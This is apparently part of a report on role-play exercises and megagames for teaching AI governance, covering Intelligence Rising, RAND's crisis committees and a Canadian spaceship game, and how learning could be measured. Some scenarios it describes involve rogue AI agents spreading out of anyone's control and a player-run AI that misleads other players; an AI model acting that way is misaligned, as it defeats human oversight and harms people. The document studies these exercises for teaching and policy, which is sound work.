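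The interviews could answer some of the questions that the form leaves open. An interviewer could ask what a player meant by transparency, such as explaining an AI decision or disclosing a secret contract. Interviews could also show whether people learned about privacy from the research table, a negotiation or the check on personal data, which would help other designers decide what to copy. But they couldn't make up for the lack of a measurement before play, and people who agree to an interview may have enjoyed the game more than the rest.

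As of December 2025, the project page listed no publication based on the interviews and no later session of *Age of Intelligence*, although the evaluation had mentioned lecturers who wanted to play it with their students. All the published results therefore come from the 50-minute pilot and the first full-length game.

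## What do players of AI race and crisis exercises learn?

Far more people have role-played the future of AI in smaller exercises than in *Age of Intelligence*, and many of them work on AI or in government. Intelligence Rising, a game in which governments and companies race to develop powerful AI, dates from 2018. RAND, an American research organisation that advises on public policy, has run imaginary AI crises for officials and analysts since 2025. A few players have written that such an exercise gave them a new sense of how things could go wrong. But most published findings concern what the organisers learned by watching, and there seems to be no published comparison of players' understanding before and after.

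### How Intelligence Rising works

Shahar Avin of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) got the idea for *Intelligence Rising* in 2017, when he joined a three-person role-play about AI at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. That role-play "did not end well", according to CSER's page on the project.

For two years Avin's version was also free role-play. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes more than 30 events with 3 to 70 players each. Players chose their own roles, such as minister, general, executive or campaigner, and could attempt anything they had time for. A facilitator, acting as game master, decided the results. Players had to be realistic without being too cautious. As a rule of thumb, one action in ten should be something the player thought the real person had only a 10% chance of doing. This is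 sensible because a group that always picks the most likely move will produce fewer surprises than the real world does.

A game had four to eight turns, each representing one or two years. In every turn, the players negotiated and took private and public actions, and the facilitator told them how the world had changed. A company could use a private action to start a secret research project, and a government could use one to spy on such a project. In the debrief, the facilitator revealed what had stayed hidden and asked players which rulings they disagreed with, partly to expose gaps in the facilitator's knowledge.

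In one game in Cambridge, three players took the roles of presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. The game's story ended in 2035, with unemployment at 17.1% but most people kept content by a universal basic income. China was preparing to build a small city on Mars. Someone had developed artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task as well as a person, and sources' confidence that it was safe ranged from 25% to 75%. Stories like this are fun to take part in but hard to compare, and they depend heavily on how the facilitator thinks the world works.

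So the developers gave the new version fixed roles for eight players in four pairs: the president and defence minister of China, the president and defence secretary of the United States, and the chief executive and AI lab head of both Tencent and Alphabet. Each player received a sheet describing their character and organisation. A chief executive who wanted products to sell now had a reason to argue with a lab head who wanted to do basic research.

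The developers also set the course of research with a technology tree, a chart of technologies in which players must make progress on earlier ones before they can work on later ones. Each technology makes certain products and capabilities possible, and a card for each product lists the technology it requires and its effects on the game. The facilitator no longer has to decide from scratch whether a company could plausibly build something.

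Each organisation has a limited amount of AI "talent", which it divides every turn between research and products. A project gets one die for each talent assigned to it. Suppose, for illustration, that a project succeeds if any of its dice shows a six. A lab would then succeed 17% of the time with one talent, 42% with three and 67% with six. Doubling the talent doesn't double the chance of success, and a small rival can still succeed first. If two labs have three talents each and one poaches a talent from the other, its chance rises to 52% and the other's falls to 31%. Players can work out from this why a company might prefer hiring a rival's researchers to training its own.

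Another measure, "world chaos", represents global instability, including the harm AI does to third parties and the way AI hype can distract governments from inequality or climate change. Unlike the trust track in *Age of Intelligence*, which belongs to a single team, chaos affects everyone. A company that launches a disruptive product keeps the profit, but its rivals share the instability.

The game has kept changing. CSER lists five versions, including a board game and a free-form role-play for large groups, and says that later work added victory conditions and simplified the technology. A charity, Technology Strategy Roleplay, has overseen it since 2022. A standard session now has four to twelve players and lasts about four hours. Each turn represents two years, and a session often covers ten to fourteen years.

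Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that the game typically has four teams, representing governments and companies. With at most twelve players, each team has about three. The game is much smaller than a megagame, so everyone can keep track of all four teams, and nobody plays the press or an activist. Only the free-form version for large groups comes near the size of a megagame.

### What the facilitators saw in 43 games

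The fullest account of play comes from the people who ran the games. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games of Intelligence Rising held over four years. Players have included several cohorts of doctoral students in AI and people at leading AI laboratories. A specialist in drawing out expert judgement questioned the three senior facilitators about what decision-makers ought to know about AI over the next ten years, which storylines and strategies kept recurring, and how running the game had changed their own views.

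Their answers yielded twelve groups of recurring behaviour. Players often reached international agreements on AI, but these were often fragile. Teams widely used cyberattacks, above all for espionage, which makes a lab's security matter as much as its research. Unexpected crises could abruptly change the course of a game. The facilitators also thought that governments and the public would always be dealing with the effects of the previous generation of AI unless they regulated the pace of progress or invested in looking ahead.

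According to Axios, the developers saw technology companies race each other in most games. The companies stressed safety when talking to governments but often gave it a lower priority internally. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying its system. The developers also concluded that misinformation and bias would cause problems well before anybody built very powerful AI.

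Several of these patterns appeared in the first games with fixed roles. Avin and colleagues found that a good outcome for everyone often required cooperation on safety, and that players cooperated more easily when they started early or saw a common threat, such as a dangerous system close to completion. But in almost every game, players spent all the resources they could on more advanced technology, even when its value was unclear and earlier advances had caused harm.

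The three facilitators have watched dozens of games, so their account is good evidence of what tends to happen in them, but weaker evidence of why. For example, a player who receives talent every turn, and can spend it only on research or products, will naturally do a lot of research. The facilitators also helped design the rules and ruled on many of the actions whose patterns they later described.

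The evidence is weakest on what the players learned. Gruetzemacher and colleagues identify places where they believe the game exposed participants to the complexity and uncertainty of governing AI, but exposure to complexity can leave someone merely confused. Avin and colleagues report that most players wanted to play again and many wanted to read more about organisations, roles or strategy. This interest is useful to a teacher, who can set the reading while students still want it, but it is weak evidence of what they understood.

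The developers also had some of the same problems as the Amsterdam team. Options multiplied quickly as technologies became available, and overwhelmed players chose at random, picked something good enough, or aimed for a single distant technology. Players knew roughly what an American president cares about and could do, but often didn't know the same about the head of an AI lab. Avin and colleagues concluded that everyone gets more from the game if the players start with more background knowledge. Some Amsterdam players also struggled because they lacked knowledge, so a class should probably read about the actors before playing, not only afterwards.

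### Inside one game

The game master and three of the five players in one online session wrote down what happened and how they interpreted it. Their accounts show that players of the same game can learn very different things.

Two people playing the United States spent several turns negotiating what the players called the Singapore Agreement. Under it, Washington would stop Alphabet from making AI more capable, Beijing would do the same with Tencent, and everybody would share their safety research. The Americans expected this to freeze the race, but the game master had the AI companies that nobody was playing carry on with their research.

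China's player had played before and had been secretly building up cyber power since the first turn. Once the Americans realised that China might win this way, they agreed to ignore Alphabet's research into autonomous cyber weapons, which breached the treaty they had sponsored. Alphabet went further and openly researched a technology that brought AGI within reach. China answered with cyberattacks and a military strike on Alphabet's headquarters, which left the company a single talent for its attempt at AGI, and the die roll failed. An American nuclear attack didn't save the United States, and a coalition led by China took over the world and spent years on safety checks before deploying its own AI.

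One of the Americans was unnerved by how easily a slim chance of winning had overcome the wish to cooperate. The player had about two minutes to order the US military to stop Alphabet, and froze. Until then, the player had never had a gut sense of how that sort of mistake could end in catastrophe. Of everything the participants wrote, this comes closest to what teachers hope for from a role-play, because the player already knew the argument but felt its force under pressure.

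The player of China learned that opportunists who make easy gestures of goodwill and hide their intentions can get the better of people who are open about their good intentions. While copying out a second draft of the treaty, this player had left out a clause in which China promised not to hack anyone and gave up a point of cyber power. The Americans were short of time and signed without noticing, which illustrates why negotiators compare drafts line by line.

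Alphabet's player concluded that the research should have been secret, or that the company should have won support for it first. The research was public only because the player didn't understand how secret actions worked, and the game master agreed that secrecy would have been more realistic. Each of these conclusions fits what happened in the game, but a teacher would not want students to learn only to hide dangerous research. The debrief has to compare the three accounts, so that Alphabet's player hears what the Americans were thinking when the treaty collapsed.

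The players also doubted the game's realism. The US player wondered whether they had been playing a plausible administration or an altruist who had somehow got into government, and thought they had switched between the two. China's player guessed that real Chinese leaders would care less about their reputation abroad and more about keeping their positions at home. The US player also noticed that the game allowed only one side to win or everyone to lose, and wanted a version in which all sides could win together. Such criticism is a form of learning, since a player has to understand a model fairly well to say what is wrong with it. But these players chose to write about a game they had enjoyed and recommended, so other players may have learned much less.

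### RAND's crisis committees

RAND's Infinite Potential exercises are much less like games. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes one scenario in detail. Ten to sixteen people meet for two hours without preparation. They play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the American president in a crisis, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. Players represent their department's interests but needn't imitate any real secretary of state.

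In the first turn of *Robot Insurgency*, an expert briefs the committee on a cyberattack that has struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who did it. The committee questions the expert, discusses courses of action that its staff has prepared, and advises the president. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents outside anyone's control, which are spreading through the world's computer systems and have begun to take over factories. The players advise the president again and then look back at their first recommendations.

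The players soon realised that the right response depended on who was responsible. If China had launched the attack, they would regard it as an act of war and want to deter further moves, for example against Taiwan. If a rogue AI had done it, they would need China's help at once to lock down networks. The government could hardly do both, so they looked for measures worth taking either way, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

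A teacher could use this structure almost unchanged. Players make decisions with incomplete information, and a turn later they learn what the consequences of a wrong guess would have been. An ethics class could replace the cyberattack with a hospital's diagnostic system that has begun to miss cancers, without telling players whether the cause is bad data, a careless update or sabotage. A committee of twelve would need only one facilitator and one person to give the briefing.

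RAND, however, built the exercise to gather ideas. Notetakers record what players argued about, which capabilities they wished the government had, and which response plans, or "playbooks", should be written in advance. Analysts then compare several runs and publish a list of the ideas. For instance, Smith and colleagues report that players in four runs of *Robot Insurgency* wanted a way to shut down particular robots and vehicles without shutting down all of them, and a team that could quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI model.

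Fifty people played in those four runs, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. All 11 players in the last run came from government, whereas the third run had one current or former official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior. The recommendations therefore do not quite reflect what experienced officials would want, although some of the players had held the posts they were playing.

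Other reports in the series use much the same method. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) opened the series with an exercise about a sudden jump in the race for AGI. As RAND researcher Rich Girven describes it, China announces a 200-billion-dollar programme to reach AGI within a year, and an American company claims to have reached it already and asks Washington for help. Across six runs, players wanted a credible way to check such a claim. In all, Girven counts 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of players' time, which works out at 13 or 14 people per two-hour session.

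A later RAND report covers 26 games played between June 2025 and February 2026. Each used one of five scenarios, including *Cyber Surprise*, *Remote Control* and *European Energy*. Players had to devise immediate and longer-term responses to a world where AGI was developing faster than anyone could govern it. The report collects the issues they raised and the plans they thought necessary.

Another report, RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, covers seven games held between June 2025 and April 2026. Former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers again played the Principals Committee. In the scenario, China uses disinformation to exploit Americans' anger about AI safety and lost jobs, and the campaign escalates to physical attacks on AI facilities. Players struggled to tell protest from foreign interference in time to act. They also noted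 that state and local officials might face the attack first, without clear communication with Washington.

One of RAND's takeaways is that hostile messages succeed because people already distrust the government and AI companies, not because the messages are convincing. That may well be true, but the game can't show it. RAND's researchers wrote the campaign and every participant played a senior official, so nobody played a member of the public who could believe or reject the messages. The takeaway records what well-informed people think. In *Age of Intelligence*, a journalist could at least try to convince other players of a story they might not believe.

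A RAND exercise is also less like a megagame than Intelligence Rising is, because it has a single committee whose members all work for the same president and hear the same briefing. The Treasury and the Pentagon may disagree, but neither can make a secret deal with China, because nobody plays China.

RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) presents a game about relations between states as a way to explore how national leaders might make decisions while AGI enters their societies and brings economic, military and cultural challenges. The lessons concern how states might behave and how to design such a game. *Tsunami* is closer in subject to an AI megagame than the committee exercises are, but RAND's summary doesn't give the number of players or teams, or mention any measure of what the players learned.

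### Who plays the AI?

No one plays the AI in *Robot Insurgency* or in the standard version of Intelligence Rising. In the RAND scenario the rogue agents don't communicate, and the players guessed at their motives. The players told RAND that they needed to better understand what goals such a system might have and how to talk to it.

In the tabletop exercise run by the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, a player does act as the AI systems and decides what they are trying to achieve, while others play governments and companies. The other players then have to deal with someone who has separate aims and can answer questions, make offers and mislead them. They have to decide what evidence would persuade them to trust the AI, a question that is harder to skip when someone is playing that role.

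Players decide the AI's character, though, and a quick-witted player can make it more cunning or more charming than any evidence supports. Real AI systems would also exist in enormous numbers, and one player pointed out that the exercise can represent the public's AIs only crudely because nobody can write out millions of separate goals.

The organisers can change the starting conditions to see how much depends on one actor. A participant described two sessions. In the first, the American government was much more competent, and more worried about catastrophe, than the participant expected of the real one, and it led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible. In the other, called "Optimal China", the Chinese government was competent and worried, and it would accept neither a risk of human extinction nor American dominance. A class would learn more from two such runs than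 from one, since students could see which results depended on the government's attitude and which appeared both times.

In another comment, a player said China could have been bolder and wanted to play again, this time pressing hard for a deal early on. Testing that plan would be the last step in Kolb's cycle, but most students never get a second game.

The exercise is much smaller than a megagame, and most roles have only one player. Someone who plays a whole government doesn't have to persuade a colleague before signing a treaty, so there is less opportunity for the disagreements within teams that *Age of Intelligence* creates with its sealed goals. The published evidence about learning consists of recollections like these.

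### Gathering ideas or teaching players

An organiser may run an exercise to learn from the players or to help the players learn, and the two purposes call for different designs. Most of the value of a RAND session is in the notes taken during it, whereas a class would lose very little without notes because what matters there is what the students remember.

When an exercise is meant to gather ideas, it makes sense to recruit people who already know a lot, repeat the same scenario with different groups, and let players talk without correcting them. Disagreement is useful, as are strange suggestions that turn out to be right. When the exercise is meant to teach, the organiser has to notice mistakes, leave time to discuss them, and give shy players something to do. Players who return for a second session are a problem for analysts who want independent opinions, but in a course they may be learning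 the most.

The main exercises compare as follows, with the Amsterdam game for reference.

| Exercise | Players | Teams | Main purpose | Published evidence that players learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | 4–12 in a standard session | usually four, of governments and companies | teaching, with some study of players | general feedback, facilitators' impressions, a few players' accounts |
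| RAND's Infinite Potential | 10–16 | one committee | gathering policy ideas | none; reports list what players recommended |
| *Tsunami* | not stated in RAND's summary | not stated in RAND's summary | studying how states might act | none in the summary |
| AI Futures Project's exercise | one small group | mostly single roles, including the AI | exploring scenarios | individual players' recollections |
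| *Age of Intelligence* | about 30 | five, plus press and an activist | teaching | 28 questionnaires on perceived learning |

The organisers don't always keep the purposes apart. *"Day After" AGI Games*, RAND's introduction to the programme, says that its hundreds of simulations prepare policymakers and others for disruption by AI and help them refine how they make decisions in a crisis. Girven also describes the games as a way to rehearse a response before a crisis. Rehearsal may well help, since an official who has once had to ask whether an attack came from China or from a runaway program will probably ask sooner the next time. But RAND's reports contain recommendations for governments and no evidence that players later made better decisions.

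RAND may already have some evidence on whether players learn during a session. At the end of the second turn, the facilitator asks players to reassess the advice they gave in the first. If the notes record many players explaining why they would now act differently, that would be a modest sign of learning. Smith and colleagues use the notes to identify issues, capabilities and plans, but don't count these changes of mind.

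Intelligence Rising has clearer educational aims. CSER wants the game to convey lessons from research on AI governance, and to let researchers study how players think about conflict and long chains of consequences. It also wants officials and students to find "radically transformative" AI more plausible, meaning AI that would change most of society more or less irreversibly. This last aim concerns belief more than knowledge, since a player could become convinced that such AI is coming soon and still be unable to explain how an agreement to limit it would work. The developers chose to speed up AI progress in the game, which encourages this belief, and Avin and colleagues say they point out the bias in every debrief.

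CSER also reports that organisers survey participants before and after play, observe them during it, and have the facilitator assess the exercise. The surveys could provide the baseline that the Amsterdam study lacked. CSER promises academic publications based on this evaluation, but the paper on 43 games relies on the facilitators' experience. Until the survey results come out, teachers have slightly better evidence for the Amsterdam game, even though many more people have played Intelligence Rising.

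The technology tree and RAND's second turn are probably the most useful features to borrow for a course. A simplified tree would spare control players many rulings on what a company can build. A second briefing that overturns the first would give every team the same reason to reconsider a decision, and the teacher could collect both versions of the decision in writing. Neither feature requires students to believe that AGI is close. A class that wants to discuss loss of control could have one student play the AI, but should ask that student in the debrief which of the AI's motives came from the role sheet and which the student made up during play.

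## What have megagames on other subjects taught?

The strongest written evidence that megagame players can apply what they learned in a course comes from *Den of Wolves*, the spaceship game that Tsang ran at Carleton University. After the game, his students explained their decisions, and he graded the explanations. Other teachers have run games about climate change, water shortages and international trade, but they mostly asked players what they thought of the experience.

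### One fleet, two endings

Every ship in *Den of Wolves* produces some of what the fleet needs and lacks the rest. The hydrogen mining vessel, for example, can make water and has a shuttle for moving goods, but it grows little food and can't repair or defend itself. Tsang explains that the ships' needs add up to one optimisation problem for the whole fleet, deciding who should produce what and who should receive it so that scarce supplies do the most good. Players can't see this at first. Each crew knows its own ship, enemies keep attacking, and rival nations argue in a council, so the shortages look like separate deals.

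The 2022 class never solved the problem. Students on the battle cruiser, which leads the fleet, offered protection from attacks in exchange for resources. Other crews considered this coercion, and cooperation broke down while the enemy did serious damage. The main resource-producing ships then formed their own faction. The class had the right idea at one point. Early on, a student from the battle cruiser had gone round the fleet to find out what each ship had and wanted, and another student remembered talk of central control "before everyone completely lost their trust" in the cruiser.

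The 2023 class recognized what kind of problem it faced and let the battle cruiser manage the production of critical resources for everyone. One student, whose ship gave up its main bargaining chip, objected only mildly for fear of hurting their reputation. A few rounds later the system was clearly working, and the facilitators congratulated the class and ended the game.

The same game led to a collapse of trust in one class and to central planning that worked in the other, so a teacher can't count on it to demonstrate either. The 2023 students may have had some help from stories they had heard about the first game, though Tsang had changed some details and at least one of the stories was wrong.

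### Explaining decisions in the language of the course

The game came after nine weeks of lectures, so students already knew the theory. Afterward, each crew that included students handed in one assignment. Each student wrote a paragraph about how they had made decisions at one or two important moments, and the group wrote about what it would have done differently if it had known what the other teams wanted. Tsang graded how accurate and clear these accounts were and how well they used course terms.

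One of the best answers describes a contract from the 2022 game. A crew agreed to share its research with another ship in return for one unit of water per turn. A student used game theory to work out that once the other ship had the research, its dominant strategy (its best choice whatever anyone else did) would be to stop sending water. The crew therefore made the other ship sign a contract that the battle cruiser and the council would enforce, so that breaking the promise would bring a penalty.

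A crew in the 2023 game ruthlessly but soundly applied the idea of valuation, meaning how much a buyer would give up to get something. It stockpiled water, waited until an attack had damaged the fleet's water production, and then held out for a higher price, inferring that everyone now valued water more.

Students also noticed where the theory was hard to apply. The crew with the contract said it had not held an English auction, in which bidders keep raising an open price, because it had time for only one round of bids. Tsang wanted students to discover such limits, since classroom exercises rarely involve a crowd, a deadline and missing information.

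Some answers misused terms. Several groups called the battle cruiser's demand for protection fees "blackmail", which properly means demanding something in return for keeping a secret. Tsang suspects that somebody made the accusation during the game and others adopted it. The student who proposed the fees wrote that the arrangement had seemed "Pareto optimal", which means nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. The student probably meant a Pareto improvement, a change that benefits someone and harms nobody, because they went on to write that the defenceless ships should have welcomed it.

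Markers can be too generous as well. When another ship broke an agreement, a 2023 crew refused fuel to everyone until it received what it was owed. Tsang presents this as the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. The crew had issued an ultimatum only in the everyday sense, which has only a weak connection to the theory.

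### Why a graded explanation is better evidence

Only seven of the 42 students who played answered the course survey. Six agreed that the game had helped them put concepts from the course into context, and one disagreed. The survey was optional and online, and the players had already received a separate paper form about the game, which may have made them less willing to answer the survey.

Even 42 survey answers would have revealed little about understanding, because students can rate a game by how much they enjoyed the day, however much they understood. Nobody would have discovered the confusion about blackmail from the survey, and the confused students might well have given the game top marks. A written explanation lets a reader identify mistakes and see what a student learned, so a teacher can tell that one crew understood enforcement while another still needs help with Pareto optimality.

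The assignments still don't show that the game taught these concepts, because the lectures had covered them and Tsang had no comparison group. The students who did the independent assignment instead of playing might have served as one, but they had chosen not to play and may have differed in other ways. It is also unclear when the students thought of the concepts. They knew they would be graded on their use of course terms, so the student with the contract may have reasoned about dominant strategies during the game or only thought of the phrase while writing a week later. Tsang acknowledges this by analysing only what students wrote, not what they had been thinking.

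He also taught the course, helped referee the game and analysed the assignments. He was looking for successful uses of the theory and says there were unsuccessful ones too, but he doesn't say how many there were of each. The examples therefore show that some students could use the theory successfully, but not how common this was.

Tsang also saw more interest in the subject after the game, and a few students went on to research projects or graduate school. He calls the evidence for this interest anecdotal, but it is the only sign in any of these studies that a game's effects lasted more than a few weeks.

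### A county with a changing climate

The Climate Change Megagame took place on 21 November 2020 and was set in Östergötland, the Swedish county around Linköping. According to Linköping University's *The Climate Change Megagame*, players act as politicians, business representatives and, in many cases, ordinary residents. They must respond to changes based on forecasts from the Swedish Meteorological and Hydrological Institute, and their goals may conflict with decisions made in Stockholm or Brussels. The game runs to 2100 according to the project page, but to 2050 according to the news report on the November event. The organisers may have shortened the period when they moved the game online.

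Two of the researchers, Ola Uhrqvist and Ola Leifler, hosted the event from a studio on the stage of the conference centre where the players were meant to gather. Most players joined from Sweden, and others from Romania, Britain, Canada and Hong Kong. During the game, drought and large forest fires struck the county. Linköping University reports that companies in the small town of Kinda wanted good transport and were willing to help pay for it, so Kinda got high-speed trains and an airport for electric aircraft.

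Kinda's airport could lead to a good discussion of who pays for a climate transition and who benefits. It could also leave players thinking that small towns usually get airports when local firms ask for them. Which lesson players take away depends on whether someone raises the matter afterwards, for instance by asking what the towns without rich companies received.

Leifler, who led the event, called it a great success ten days later. He said it had stimulated the kind of discussion the organisers had hoped for, and that participants had taken their roles seriously and looked for partners. The news report doesn't mention any test or survey.

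*Citizens’ views on climate-change adaptation* (Uhrqvist, Leifler and Persson, 2021), the project's own study of participants' views, followed a year later. Palha and colleagues summarise its finding as a rise in awareness of climate adaptation (coping with a changed climate) and mitigation (limiting the change), but give no figures. Someone can become more aware that forest fires threaten the county and still not know what a municipality could do about them. The people who spent a Saturday playing a game about climate change were probably also more concerned than most already. And since the game took place online, the finding is weak evidence of what players learn when they are all in one room.

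Leifler has since shown teachers a version for players in one room. Mirjam Glessmer, who blogs about teaching and oceanography, was one of 27 teachers at a demonstration. In *Megagames demo with Ola Leifler*, she describes playing a pensioner on a low income who had worked hard all their life and now had plenty of time to attend meetings and tell others about it. Facilitators could close the stock exchange because of extreme weather, or end the game a round early. Glessmer found the demonstration chaotic and thought this was the point, because players can't understand the whole system and work out the best strategy. She thinks they learn that they need to talk and work together.

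This lesson is very different from the one in *Den of Wolves*, which has a solution that a class can find. Tsang could tell whether his students had understood the fleet's problem by whether they described it correctly. It is much harder to tell whether Glessmer's colleagues now understand why collaboration matters, and most would have agreed that it does before they played.

Linköping University's *Switching the Current* describes the Swedish researchers' follow-up project, which involved three universities and received 8.9 million kronor from the Swedish Energy Agency between 2021 and 2024. University of Skövde's *Turning the power* appears to describe the same project, a game about a county's energy system for 20 to 100 players, with six play tests. One of the original aims was a university course in which students would develop and run a megagame. Developing and running a megagame may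 teach more than playing one, because a designer has to decide how the parts of the system affect one another.

### Two games in Mexico

Two studies from the Tecnológico de Monterrey, a private Mexican university, show how loosely teachers use the word "megagame". The first, by Martinez Ludert Muñoz de Cote, Olivas Castellanos and Ramírez-Cavazos in *Kuxtal*, tested a game about water in 2023 with 24 industrial design students living in Hermosillo, a desert city that takes most of its water from shrinking underground reserves.

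The students formed four towns in a dried-out fantasy world. They played for six days, spending about half an hour in class and half an hour outside it each day. Each player had to hand in one blue stone a day to stay alive, and players earned stones by completing cards. For an action card, they might water a plant in their neighbourhood, and for a research card, they might find three examples of "virtual water", the water that goes into making a product. The teacher checked the evidence and handed out the stones. Each day a die roll determined which town played a monster that harmed the world and which other town called on a shaman who helped it. The game ended when the towns had together removed 20 grey cards from the map.

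The towns in *Kuxtal* share one goal, so the game has little of the conflict that makes players bargain in a megagame. It is closer to a cooperative board game combined with homework, a format that may be a good way to get students to do the assigned work.

The students then rated 26 statements about motivation on a six-point scale. Seventeen of the 24 students strongly agreed that they enjoyed the teaching methods, five agreed or partly agreed, and two disagreed. Eighteen strongly agreed that the methods caught their attention. These are good results for a university class, but there was no comparison class, and six of the 26 statements were about the teacher, including whether the teacher was friendly.

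Martinez Ludert Muñoz de Cote and colleagues also wanted to make students more aware of water problems and to encourage research and action. None of the 26 statements mentions water, and only three relate to research and action, by covering whether students expected the game to be relevant or useful later. Palha and colleagues cite *Kuxtal* as evidence that megagames increase awareness of issues such as sustainability, but the *Kuxtal* study didn't measure awareness. The teacher's record of completed cards was better evidence, since it could have shown whether students found correct examples of virtual water, but the published results don't include it.

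In the second game, which lasted one hour, a class of 21 international business students negotiated the price of a phone made in China for the American market. Castillo Moreno and Caudillo Melgoza describe it in *谈判* (*Tánpàn*, Chinese for "negotiation"). The students worked in seven teams, each with a manufacturer, an exporter and a seller, and had to speak English.

Each role had private information. The manufacturer knew that a phone cost $400 to make, but only $250 if the order exceeded 5,000 phones. The exporter knew that shipping cost $100 per phone. The seller knew that about 8,000 people would buy one, that they would pay at most $650, and that each sale cost $25. If a team sold 4,000 phones at the top price, each phone cost $525 in total and the three players shared a profit of $500,000. If it sold 8,000, the cost per phone fell to $375 and the profit rose to $2.2 million. Only the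 manufacturer knew about the discount and only the seller knew about the demand, so players who argued about the price without sharing what they knew could miss most of the profit.

Like *Den of Wolves*, this elegant exercise has a good solution that players find by combining what several of them know. But most of the bargaining happened inside teams of three, so Wallman's objection to calling fifty two-player games a megagame applies here too.

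Unlike Carleton's, the grading depended on results in the game. The team with the best result received the highest grade. Among the other teams, the student with the highest profit in each role also received the highest grade, and everyone else lost 20% if they had met their role's objective and 60% if they hadn't. One team worked out that it could come first by giving the exporter almost no profit. That team understood the rules well, but another student who understood the figures just as well could have lost 60% because of a stubborn partner. At Carleton, by contrast, one crew from the first game could have failed at everything and still written an excellent assignment.

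Students also had to calculate their profits and compare them with other teams', which might have shown how well they understood the exercise. However, the study's evidence comes mainly from a group interview straight after the game. One student said, "I learned that you cannot only think of yourself when negotiating." Others said they had become less embarrassed about speaking English. Castillo Moreno and Caudillo Melgoza conclude that the game gave students a deeper understanding of negotiation than traditional teaching, but they compared the two only on satisfaction. Overall satisfaction in the professor's evaluation was 5% higher than when the class had run without the game. With 21 students, a difference this small could easily come from having different students in the class.

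The deals students made are the most convincing results. The teachers had encouraged them to negotiate long-term arrangements as well as a single sale, and some agreed on discounts on future orders, exclusive rights to later models, or accessories that made a higher price acceptable. One team wrote a long-term contract and earned extra marks for it. These students had at least seen that a negotiation can create value as well as divide it, though the teachers' encouragement and earlier courses in their degree may have helped.

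### What could carry over to AI governance

The findings about bargaining should carry over best to AI, because they don't depend on facts about spaceships or phones. If an AI company gave a government its safety research now in return for access to health data over the next five years, the government would be tempted to break the deal once it had the research, like the ship that received research for water. The company would need the same kind of enforcement. A student's explanation of this would still be correct if the technology changed.

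In the 2023 game, the fuel ship's crew had a monopoly and deliberately kept fuel scarce to keep it valuable. The other ships still liked the crew because they thought it was keeping them alive. The previous year, the battle cruiser's crew had lost everyone's trust by openly asking for payment. In an AI game, a company that limits access to its best model might be acting out of caution, protecting its prices, or both. Students who have just accepted such a company's explanation could be asked to look for evidence that would distinguish these motives.

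Grading would be harder than at Carleton. A dominant strategy has one definition, so Tsang can tell whether a student has used it properly. Some questions in AI governance are nearly as clear, such as whether software for ranking job applicants counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act. But no teacher can say whether an international agreement to limit AI research would hold, because experts disagree about how quickly the technology will develop and how well anyone could check compliance. A teacher could still grade whether students state their assumptions and what would change their minds. Two teachers would probably disagree about these grades more often than two game theorists would about the use of a dominant strategy, so the grades would be weaker evidence.

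The awareness that the Linköping study reports carries over less well to AI games. Its players reacted to forecasts from a national weather institute, but designers of an AI game have no forecast with similar authority. If players come away more worried about AI, their worry partly reflects the designers' guess about the future.

The timing of the game matters too. Teachers in Amsterdam mostly saw the format as an introduction, but the Carleton students played after their lectures, so their results don't show that students who play in the first week would give good explanations. A class that wants similar results should play near the end of the course, when students have something to apply.

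Tsang suggests AI safety, privacy and government regulation as subjects for future games. His assignment would need few changes to suit them. Each student could choose one decision from the game and explain which ethical principle or legal duty it involved, and the group could write what it would have done if it had known the others' sealed goals. The answers would also show what students mean by transparency, which the Amsterdam questionnaire did not make clear.

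## How could a change in understanding be measured?

A game about AI governance could change what players know, how well they see other people's reasons, how they judge trade-offs, or what they want governments to do. Each kind of understanding needs its own measure, since a student might learn which uses of AI the EU AI Act bans without understanding why anyone would want them. On the Amsterdam form, players reported what they thought they had learned, which didn't test any of these kinds of understanding.

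### Four kinds of understanding

| What may change | Measure | What the student does |
|---|---|---|
| knowledge of facts | short test | sorts ten uses of AI into the AI Act's risk levels |
| judgement about trade-offs | scored case analysis | advises a city on whether to buy software that flags welfare fraud |
| grasp of other actors' reasons | perspective-taking task | predicts which concerns matter most to people in a particular job |
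| attitudes | opinion questions, with a delayed follow-up | says how strictly governments should control AI, and why |

Facts are the easiest to test. A student who guesses among four risk levels will get two or three of the ten uses right on average, so a score of 3 is little evidence that the student knows the material. The teacher needs two versions of the test, because students who see the same questions twice may remember them. Half the class can take version A before the game and version B after it, while the other half does the reverse, so any difference in difficulty cancels out.

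A case analysis comes closest to measuring what most teachers want from a megagame. For the welfare software, the teacher could give one point for each ethical problem a student identifies, one for a safeguard that would address it, and one for a drawback of that safeguard. A student who writes that the software might flag honest claimants earns one point. A student who also writes that a caseworker should check each flag before any payment stops, and that these checks would use up some of the staff time the software was meant to save, earns three. The case must be new to everyone, or the players will repeat what happened in the game. Carleton's graded assignment tested similar skills, but only after play and only on players' own decisions.

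Perspective-taking is harder to measure, because people can feel that they understand an opponent and be wrong. *Learning to Deliberate Through Hybrid Role-Playing Games* (2026) reports on six sessions of *Empaville*, a 90-minute role-play about how a fictional city should spend part of its budget. The 118 participants, in Britain and Morocco, said that the game had helped them take other perspectives, but nobody checked whether they had understood those perspectives accurately.

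A teacher could check this by asking several data-protection officers to rank five concerns about a new product, such as cost, consent and delay, and then asking students to predict the ranking. Five concerns make ten pairs, and a student who guesses will put about five pairs in the right order. The question should be about a job the student didn't play, since a student who spent the afternoon as a data-protection officer has practised the answer.

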